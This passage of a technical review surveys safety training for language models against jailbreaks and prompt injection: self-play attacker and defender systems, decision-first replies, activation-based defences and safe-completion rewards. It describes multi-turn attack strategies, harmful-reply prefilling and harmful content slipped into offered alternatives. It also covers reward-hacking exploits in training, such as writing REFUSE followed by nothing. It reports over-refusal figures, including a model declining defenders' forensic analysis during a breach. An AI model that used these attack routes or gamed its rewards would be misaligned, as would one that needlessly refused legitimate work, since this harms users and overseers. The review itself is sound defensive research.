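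OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, a production model. The company had used earlier versions of GPT-Red this way since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 trained on these attacks alongside a wide range of ordinary and safety tasks. GPT-Red is a source of attack data here, much like X-Teaming, except that it has learned from its own successes and failures.

It is uncertain how far this success applies to refusals. A model can often tell that it shouldn't obey a prompt injection from where the text appears, but this doesn't help it distinguish a pharmacist from a poisoner, since both write in the same chat window with the same authority. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on content-policy jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help. They plan to expand both.

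### The cost of a second player

Self-play on small models is cheap. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on four H200 graphics processors, with these training times:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-only | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Defender-only, with fine-tuning | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

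Without fine-tuning, the attacker adds 44% to 48% to the training time. With fine-tuning, it adds no time on Llama and about 15% on Qwen. A complete self-play run on Llama takes about 14 processor-hours. MAGIC needs twice as many processors because it uses four for each role. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), another system in which one model plays both roles, also reports that self-play takes more computation than supervised fine-tuning. The system saves its failures and replays them, so the defender gets more practice on attacks that keep working.

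GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest documented safety training run. Few other organizations could repeat it. But a developer can use one strong attacker against many later models, whereas the attackers in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC exist mainly to train a single defender.

### Attackers that hold a conversation

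True multi-turn self-play would let the attacker read each reply before writing its next message and train the defender on the resulting conversations. MTSA comes fairly close, but it retrains its two models in three separate rounds. GPT-Red's refusal tasks include a limited number of multi-turn attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built AdvGRPO, a system that can train on live conversations of up to five turns. The attacker sees every reply, and the conversation ends early if the attack succeeds. Their attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 91.0% of HarmBench goals after multi-turn training, compared with 79.5% for a version limited to one message. But GPT-4.1 stayed frozen throughout. When they trained attacker and defender together, the defenders they report on faced only single-message attacks.

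Those defenders show how the attacker's strength matters. All started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are percentages.

| Test | No training | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success* | | | |
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| *Harmless requests answered* | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| XSTest | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |

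Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender, but that defender also declined 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts instead of 4.4%. They say their defenders answer more XSTest prompts than AdvGame and Self-RedTeam do. However, they took the scores for those two from Paulus and colleagues, who measured even the untrained model at only 82.4%, so most of the gap seems to come from a difference in measurement.

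Their ablation also supports a warm-up for the attacker. Without it, average attack success rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so an unprepared attacker loses nearly every game and the defender has little to learn from. The WildJailbreak result had a standard deviation of 16.9 points over only three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In MAGIC, the warm-up made the defender less robust and mainly reduced over-refusal.

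Self-play over whole conversations needs a way to reward the attacker's opening messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each attacker message by how much the reply advances the harmful goal, so an innocent question that prepares a later success gets little reward by itself. A separate score for the pacing of the whole series of messages partly compensates for this. The attacker may still learn to make its harmful request too early, which would give the defender little practice against patient attackers.

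Other recent work has moved toward agents, which take actions as well as write replies. *AgentSafeEvo* (October 2026) trains attacker and defender over many steps of tool use and scores the defender's actions for both safety and usefulness. *CoDeL* (2026) describes two more systems, CoER and COPA, that train defenders against adaptive prompt injections. In this work, the danger usually builds up through the agent's actions and the material it reads, more than through a user who gradually talks the model into helping.

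## Teaching the model to decide before it replies, and separating harm in its representations

Attack collection and self-play both change which attacks a model trains on, but some researchers think what the model learns from each attack matters more. Ordinary refusal training only makes some replies more probable than others. A model can lower its loss by learning a stock opening, or by refusing anything written in a suspicious style, without getting better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. This happened in one of Wen and colleagues' ablations, where a Qwen2.5-7B defender trained only on plain requests refused about half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

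One remedy is to train the model to write down a decision, or reason through a request, before it replies. Another tries to make harmful and harmless conversations produce different activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token on the way to an output.

### A decision before every reply

ShallowDefend, from a team mostly at Microsoft Research, builds on the finding that a reply's first few tokens largely determine the rest. Qi and colleagues responded to that finding by extending safety training deeper into the reply. Ma and colleagues instead put a decision in those early tokens. At every turn, the model writes three things in order:

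1. **Intent:** what the user really wants, and whether helping could cause real harm.
2. **Decision:** COMPLY or REFUSE.
3. **Reply:** the text meant for the user.

Let $d_t$ be the intent and decision at turn $t$, and $a_t$ the reply. The model generates them as one piece of text, so

$$\pi_\theta(d_t,a_t\mid H_t)=\pi_\theta(d_t\mid H_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H_t,d_t)$$

The reply depends on the decision, which means that training the decision alone can change the reply.

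For training, Ma and colleagues mix conversations from five families of multi-turn attack with an equal number of harmless ones of similar form and length. They know in advance whether each conversation grew from a harmful or a harmless request, so a simple rule can check the decision. If $\ell(d_T)$ is the label the model writes at the last turn and $g$ is the correct one, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell(d_T)=g \text{ and } a_T\neq\emptyset\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

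The condition $a_T\neq\emptyset$ requires a non-empty reply. Without it, the model could earn the full reward in every attack by writing REFUSE and then nothing. A cap of 2,048 tokens per turn prevents a similar exploit. When the limit applied only to the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its answers in the easy early turns until it had no tokens left for the hard ones.

The main attraction of this reward is that it doesn't need a judge to score the replies, since judges introduce error. When Ma and colleagues compared six judges on 3,738 conversations, their verdicts were only moderately correlated. The model's own decision label agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

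But the reward doesn't depend on what the reply contains. A model could write REFUSE and then help an attacker, or write COMPLY and then turn away a harmless user, and earn the full reward in either case. Ma and colleagues point out that the first kind of reply would lower the safe rate, which is high, but this doesn't address the second kind. Their trained models refuse more harmless prompts than the originals, and the published scores don't separate wrong decisions from replies that contradict correct ones.

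The rule also doesn't help when harmful and harmless conversations look identical. If a share $q$ of them is harmful, complying earns $1-q$ on average and refusing earns $q$, so refusing earns more once $q$ exceeds one half. The threshold was one third under Self-RedTeam's reward, so the new rule is less biased toward refusal, though here too half of the training conversations are attacks.

### Using a judge instead

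Ma and colleagues also tried a reward from a judge that reads the whole conversation and scores the final reply 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. During an attack, the judge counts a refusal or a reply that steers toward something harmless as safe, but in a harmless conversation it counts only a helpful answer. This version gives the model a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT, for deflecting a harmful request without refusing outright.

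They leave the SAFE-REDIRECT label out of the rule-based version because, with it, an attack would have two correct decisions. A rule could accept either one. The more serious problem is that the rule couldn't check whether a redirected answer was safe, so a model could learn to write SAFE-REDIRECT before harmful help.

The judge used in training was HarmBench's 13-billion-parameter classifier. It was designed to detect harmful behaviour, so it may be poor at telling whether a harmless user got real help. The rule-based reward gave a higher average safe rate than the judge-based reward on Qwen3-8B but a lower one on Llama-3.1-8B, and Ma and colleagues say they don't know why.

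### Removing the decision, and forcing it

Asking the untrained Llama model to state an intent and a decision (COMPLY or REFUSE) raised its average safe rate from 59.9% to 66.3%, and training with the rule raised it to 90.4%. To find out which part of the format matters, Ma and colleagues trained versions of the model that each left out one part.

Removing the decision did more damage than any other change tested. The safe rate fell on every test, and against the human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model, even though the training data, the reward and the statement of intent were kept. Removing the statement of intent reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. Committing to a decision seems to make the model robust, while thinking about intent seems to help it commit to the right one. However, the rule checks the written decision, so it can't score a model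 that doesn't write one, and both versions used the judge's reward instead. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about the rule-based method, and it covers only one model.

Ma and colleagues also set the decision themselves on 104 payload turns from a single family of attack. They replaced the text before the reply with a standard passage ending in either REFUSE or COMPLY, and let the model write only the reply. When the decision was REFUSE, even models that had the instructions but no training replied safely every time, though with 104 cases the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. When the decision was COMPLY, the untrained models' rate of safe replies collapsed, while every trained model stayed far safer than its untrained counterpart.

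In the untrained models, the decision clearly controls the reply. The trained models are harder to interpret. Forcing COMPLY made almost no difference to the Llama model trained with the rule, so something besides the written label must have kept its replies safe. Ma and colleagues conclude that training makes the reply more resistant to attack, as well as the decision. This is good for safety, but it fits poorly with their claim that the defence works through the decision. They also didn't force COMPLY in harmless conversations, which would have shown whether correcting a mistaken decision is enough to prevent a needless refusal.

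Another test forced REFUSE and then wrote the first few tokens of a harmful reply for the model. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. Training helped the Llama model considerably when the harmful opening was short, but it helped Qwen3-8B only slightly, and every model's safety failed as the opening grew longer. Ordinary users can't write the model's reply, so this is more a limit of the defence than a practical weakness.

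A third probe checked whether random sampling could change the decision. It took 12 samples for each of 104 direct harmful requests, each sent as a single message. The untrained Llama model occasionally switched from REFUSE to COMPLY, and judges found about two thirds of the resulting replies harmful. The trained models never switched to COMPLY.

Ma and colleagues also measured how far training had changed the model's token probabilities, and found the largest change near the position where the decision normally appears. But they measured this on answers written by the original model, which contain no decision line, so it's hard to see how the peak could reflect the decision itself.

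### Exploring the harmful reading first

ShallowDefend's statement of intent is a single line. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) think that models need to reason much further and explore how a request could be harmful before deciding what to do. In mathematics, a reasoning model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover, and Kim and Kumar want the same for safety. A model that has worked out what the harmful version of a request would involve should be better able to recognize when the user is asking for something else.

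Kim and Kumar first checked whether existing models do this by giving 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. In most cases the reasoning stayed harmless throughout. When it became harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too. They describe much of this reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made.

Their method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning and the answer for opposite things. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the final answer, and let $M(\cdot)$ be the scores that a moderation classifier gives a text for each category of harm. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

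$$r_h(z)=\min\big(\max M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-\max M(y)$$

On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning increases with its harmfulness, up to a cap of 0.3, and the reward for the answer increases with its safety. On harmless prompts, the whole output gets a single reward for helpfulness. Half of the training prompts are harmless.

Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to every token didn't work well. Answers soon became about as safe as they could get, and the reasoning reward then dominated. The reasoning grew increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then tried updating the model only on outputs whose answers could still become safer. This made the reasoning less harmful, because harmful reasoning and harmful answers tend to occur together in the original model.

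The solution was to apply each reward only to its own part of the output. An example with invented numbers shows the difference:

| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B: harmful reasoning, partly unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: cautious reasoning, safe answer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the two rewards are summed, output B's total is below the average of 1.03, so training makes all of B less likely, including the exploration in its reasoning that training was meant to encourage. When the rewards are kept separate, B's reasoning scores above the average of 0.2 and becomes more likely, while its answer scores below the average of 0.83 and becomes less likely.

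Kim and Kumar trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters this way. They compared it with TARS, an earlier method from Kim and others that also uses reinforcement learning to make models reason before answering, but doesn't reward harmful exploration. The trade-off score in the table combines the share of single-message attacks resisted, using PAIR and GCG, with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered, across three test sets including XSTest. The last two columns give the safety of the answer, from 0 to 1, when another model has written a harmful start to the reasoning. ClearHarm and Fortress are sets of harmful prompts.

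| Model | Trade-off score | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only, 1.5B (TARS reproduction) | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards, added together, 1.5B | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both rewards, kept separate (SEAR), 1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 | not reported | not reported |

On the test with harmful beginnings, SEAR also beat the untrained Qwen3-32B, which is nearly five times its size and scored 0.752 and 0.659. However, the classifier that scored this test also supplied the training reward, and SEAR's lead over the version with added rewards is small.

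The trade-off score is questionable because it is the quadratic mean of the two rates, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which favours models whose two rates are unequal. A model that resists every attack but answers only 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, slightly more than the 0.900 for a model that achieves 90% on both. A model that refuses everything scores 0.707. The difference between 0.930 and 0.909 is therefore not enough on its own to show how much over-refusal SEAR prevents.

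SEAR also produces harmful text on purpose. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model works through how to carry out blackmail before refusing to help. A user who could read the reasoning would get some of the harmful information that the refusal was meant to withhold, so the method seems suitable only where the developer keeps the reasoning hidden. All the attacks were single messages, so it's unknown whether the model would still recover after several turns in which its own answers had helped the attacker.

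### Pushing harmful and harmless conversations apart

A model that writes down a decision before it replies must still work out which conversations are harmful. Methods that act on activations try to sharpen that distinction inside the model. The best known is circuit breaking (Zou et al., 2024), which trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations and the model can't easily continue it. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) found that this also disrupts harmless conversations whose activations lie close to harmful ones, such as one about what methamphetamine does to the body.

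X-Boundary adds a step that pushes the two groups apart. Write $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)$ for the activations that the model in training computes for an exchange $x$, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for those of the original model. Let $x^h$ be a harmful request with a harmful answer, $x^r$ a refusal of a harmful request, and $x^b$ a borderline but harmless request with a helpful answer. The method combines three losses, each averaged over its own set of examples:

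$$\mathcal{L}_e=\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathcal{R}_\theta(x^h),\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}(x^h))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathcal{R}_\theta(x^r),\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}(x^b))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\big\|\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The erase loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ turns the activations for harmful exchanges until they are at right angles to their old direction. The separate loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ does the same for refusals and borderline harmless exchanges. Lu and colleagues apply it to refusals because they expect the activations for erased harmful exchanges to end up where those for refusals are. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations for ordinary conversations, borderline harmless ones and refusals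 close to their original values.

The last two losses pull refusals in different directions wherever the representations of refusals and borderline exchanges began close together. Lu and colleagues handle this by giving erasing and separating the most weight at the start of training, then gradually shifting that weight to retaining.

They compared X-Boundary with three other methods on four chat models. In the table, "attack" is the success rate of ActorAttack, and "refused" is the share of harmless PHTest prompts that the model refused, both in percent.

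| Training | Llama-3-8B, attack | Llama-3-8B, refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attack | Qwen2.5-7B, refused | Mistral-7B, attack | Mistral-7B, refused | Qwen2.5-14B, attack | Qwen2.5-14B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 13.7 | 76.0 | 5.6 | 70.0 | 13.0 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 57.3 | 21.0 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 62.7 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 37.7 | 54.5 | 8.7 |
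| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 43.7 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 64.3 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 28.7 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |

X-Boundary made models about as robust as circuit breaking did, and they refused far fewer harmless prompts, though still at least twice as many as the original models. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed. X-Boundary also worked better than circuit breaking on two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the one built from Llama, it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34.0%, while circuit breaking cut it only to 77.5%.

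The comparison flatters X-Boundary in one respect, because only X-Boundary trained on the 500 borderline harmless prompts that Lu and colleagues had collected. Their ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, in which each row adds something to the one above, gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from (all figures in percent):

| Training | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
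|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Single-turn harmful examples | 63.0 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus harmful conversations | 15.5 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 43.7 |
| Plus borderline harmless prompts | 15.5 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Plus the separate loss (X-Boundary) | 17.5 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Most of the protection against ActorAttack came from adding attack conversations, which counts against the idea that the training method matters more than the attacks. These conversations came from SafeMTData, and so from ActorAttack itself, so a large effect is unsurprising. The single-turn examples alone halved Crescendo's success rate. The separate loss added no robustness, but it reduced over-refusal on both tests, including the handwritten XSTest prompts, where the borderline examples had barely helped. What the model learns from its data seems to matter most for how many harmless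 users it turns away.

Lu and colleagues also offer a theorem about how quickly training converges when activations form tight clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will resist attacks.

X-Boundary can also fail silently when someone applies it to a new model. Ma and colleagues found that, with its original settings, it left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged. The erase loss is a cosine and can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance and grows with the size of the activations. They measured a typical activation size of 10 on Llama-3.1-8B and 182 on Qwen3-8B. Moving the activations by a tenth of their length would therefore produce a retain loss of about 1 on Llama and about 18 on Qwen3, where it would outweigh the other loss terms. The method had no effect on Qwen3-8B until they rescaled the retain loss, and even then it worked much less well than on Llama.

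### Training with the refusal signal switched off

X-Boundary changes where harmful conversations lie in the model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead train the model to refuse after they have damaged the signal it normally uses for refusing. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. To find it, one subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is an activation, then

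$$h' = h-\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

is the same activation without its refusal component. Attacks tend to weaken this component, so removing it simulates a successful attack without anyone having to write one.

DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability $p$, then removes the refusal component from each token in a selected layer with probability $p$. At the recommended $p=0.5$, this removes it from about a quarter of all positions. The model must still refuse, sometimes after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' training.

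On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, from 87.1% to 0.2%. No other defence that Xie and colleagues tested on that model got it below 45%. On Mistral-7B, the same attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. The Llama model also refused more harmless test prompts as $p$ increased, from 20.0% at $p=0$ to 28.5% at $p=0.5$ and 49.5% at $p=1$. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 with the final method. None of the attacks was multi-turn.

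### When changing activations goes wrong

The main criticism of working on activations is that it can produce a model that is safe but useless, or one that is hardly safer than before. Liu and colleagues report both outcomes in a comparison with Self-RedTeam.

The useless model came from latent adversarial training, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied to jailbreaks and other problems. An optimizer searches for small changes to the model's activations that make a harmful answer likely, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Liu and colleagues found that this removed nearly all harmful replies. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. With Self-RedTeam, the shares were 94.8% and 96.4%.

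A model that answers only 0.4% of harmless questions is useless as an assistant, whatever its safety score. But the method probably doesn't always have this effect. Xie and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the trained model refused 28.5% of a mixture of harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. That is a lot, but less than the 39.5% for ordinary refusal training and about the same as DeepRefusal's 29.0%. The near-total refusal on Llama-3.1-8B may therefore come partly from settings that didn't suit that model, much as X-Boundary's original settings didn't suit Qwen3-8B.

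Circuit breaking had the opposite problem. In Liu and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B, it preserved the model's abilities but only lowered the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 30.3% to 29.7%. Lu and colleagues had found it highly effective on what appears to be the same model, but with severe over-refusal. Their ablation may explain the difference. When they trained with only single-turn harmful examples, attack success on ActorAttack fell modestly and over-refusal rose modestly. When they added attack conversations, attack success fell sharply and over-refusal rose sharply. Circuit breaking seems to suppress mainly the kinds of harmful text it trains on, along with other text that has similar representations.

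Xie and colleagues' evidence that circuit breaking also damages general ability may rest on a copying error. They report that the Llama-3-8B model's accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems falls from 75.4% to 42.8%, but its scores for mathematics and general knowledge after circuit breaking match those of the Mistral model with circuit breaking to two decimal places. Lu and colleagues measured almost no loss on the same Llama model, from 79.1% to 78.5%.

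Liu and colleagues didn't test X-Boundary, whose separate loss targets the over-refusal that circuit breaking causes. Their results are still a good reason to distrust any activation-based defence without over-refusal figures for the model in question.

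## Safe partial answers and checks outside the model

The methods above all train the model to choose better between helping and refusing. But many requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, so either choice is wrong for somebody. For example, *The story behind the intelligence* (2026), from the security research group Cisco Talos, reports that during a breach in July 2026, the main cloud language model at the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data, which defenders need to do.

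Some researchers want the model to give whatever part of the answer is safe. Others doubt that the model can reliably catch its own unsafe replies over a long conversation, so they add a separate monitor that can stop a reply before the user sees it.

### Rewarding the reply instead of the decision

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. (These are not the Yuan and colleagues who built XSB.) They argue that refusal training makes a model too sensitive to how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting firework material from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

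In the first of two training stages, the team gives a reasoning model a prompt and OpenAI's written safety policy, and keeps the model's reasoning and answer if the answer is safe. A new model then learns to reproduce both without seeing the policy. It learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give general guidance when the details would be risky, and to refuse with an explanation and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

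The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how well the reply follows the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h\cdot s$$

Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by offering safer alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for a dual-use request show the effect:

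| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Refusal training would reward only the bare refusal or only the full instructions, depending on how the developer labelled the request. Here the general guidance scores higher than both. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A slightly unsafe reply can score highest if the extra detail makes it helpful enough. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

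This reward also changes the problem of the pharmacist and the poisoner. Under the reward rules of Self-RedTeam and ShallowDefend, the best reply to an ambiguous conversation depended on how many such conversations were attacks. Under the OpenAI reward it doesn't, because the reward scores the text of the reply and not a guess about the user. The drawback is that the pharmacist gets the same general answer as the poisoner. Someone still has to decide how much detail is acceptable, and OpenAI's policy rules out "meaningful facilitation", or help that would materially lower the barrier to harm. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but a user who states a clear intention to cause harm is refused even general information.

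OpenAI uses its reward models to check whether a redirected answer is safe, which ShallowDefend's rule couldn't do. The method is therefore only as reliable as those models.

### How safe the partial answers are

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The two models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each.

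In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
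|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, but part of the helpfulness gain comes from the scale, at least in the automatic grading. On malicious prompts, the controlled model's helpfulness rose by more than one point out of four. However, a hard refusal scores 1 and a reply that adds safety advice scores 2, even though a would-be attacker wouldn't find that reply helpful.

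GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The difference matters for dual-use topics, where the danger depends largely on how much detail a reply gives.

An independent test found less favourable results. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and tested them on 20 models, including GPT-5.4. For the dual-use prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 58% of general answers that stayed on the risky topic to be unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% of replies were unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely.

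Leaving out the procedure doesn't make an answer safe, since an overview can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. The comparison doesn't prove that reframing causes the difference, because models may give general answers mostly to the prompts that are hardest to answer safely. The judge is also a weak measure of harm. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from people's by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while people's ratings differed from one another's by 0.56.

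Uppaal and colleagues also tried five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53% of cases, all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture in 25%. A user who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe answer nearly half the time. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for safe and helpful replies. When it failed, it could often identify afterwards that the prompt called for a restricted answer, so these failures came from including too much detail rather than from missing the risk.

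### A second model that revises replies

If a model can recognize a risky request and still answer it badly, having a second model review the draft might help. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train two models to work together in a system called WaltzRL. A conversation model writes a reply, and a feedback model labels it as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. A satisfactory reply goes to the user. Otherwise, the feedback model writes advice and the conversation model revises its reply once.

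The conversation model earns 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward depends on what its advice achieves:

$$R_{\text{feedback}}=\alpha\,(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})\,L+\lambda L+\gamma F$$

$R_{\text{before}}$ and $R_{\text{after}}$ are the conversation model's rewards for the draft and the revision. $L$ is 1 if the feedback model labelled the draft correctly, $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format, and $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Advice that repairs a bad draft earns $+\alpha$, advice that spoils a good draft earns nothing because the feedback model mislabelled the draft, and advice that changes nothing earns no improvement reward. Without the factor $L$, the feedback model labelled drafts less accurately, and its labels determine when it intervenes. Zhang and colleagues first train the feedback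 model alone and then both models together, with $\lambda$ set to zero.

Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows average percentages over three sets of single-message attacks and two sets of harmless prompts. The safeguard is Llama Guard 4, a classifier that replaces any exchange it flags as unsafe with a refusal.

| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
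| Original model with safeguard | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| One model trained with the same reward | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| One trained model with safeguard | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two untrained models working together | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Original model told the correct label | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| WaltzRL with the conversation model frozen | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

WaltzRL had the lowest rates of both errors. Attack success fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, but the training prompts also came from these two benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which wasn't used for training, attack success fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, but over-refusal fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. The evidence that WaltzRL reduces over-refusal on unfamiliar prompts is therefore weak, partly because the original model rarely over-refused on FORTRESS.

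Zhang and colleagues stress the value of detailed advice, because the original model still over-refused 16.6% of the time when told only the correct label. The fairest comparison is with the frozen version, which also leaves the conversation model untrained but gives it written advice. That version over-refused 14.2% of the time, so the advice helped a little and training the conversation model helped much more.

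The feedback model flagged a need for revision on only 6.7% of ordinary prompts, down from 42.6% before training. All the tests used single messages, so they don't show what happens when the danger builds up over several individually acceptable replies.

### Whether safe parts add up to harm

A partial answer can be safe on its own and still complete a harmful set of answers. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), an early paper to argue this, found that each turn of a harmful dialogue might contain too little to cause significant damage even when the whole dialogue contained enough. Safe-completion training seems especially exposed to this problem because it rewards a model for giving as much as it can at every turn, whereas a hard refusal gives the attacker nothing to build on.

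In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) tested GPT-5 with a multi-turn attack that keeps up an innocent pretext. They counted harmful direct answers separately from cases where the harmful content appeared only in the alternatives GPT-5 offered instead. With one attacker model, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on each of two sets of 100 harmful tasks. Direct answers accounted for 12 percentage points on one set and 11 on the other, while the alternatives, which were meant to be safe, accounted for 51 and 52.

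This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that hard refusals would have done better. The same attack succeeded against GPT-4o, an older model, 96% and 86% of the time, always through direct answers. Two older multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5 at most 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave harmful information in the alternatives it offered, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The test counts any harmful alternative as a successful attack, including one that is harmful on its own, so it doesn't isolate cases where each reply is harmless and only the combination is dangerous.

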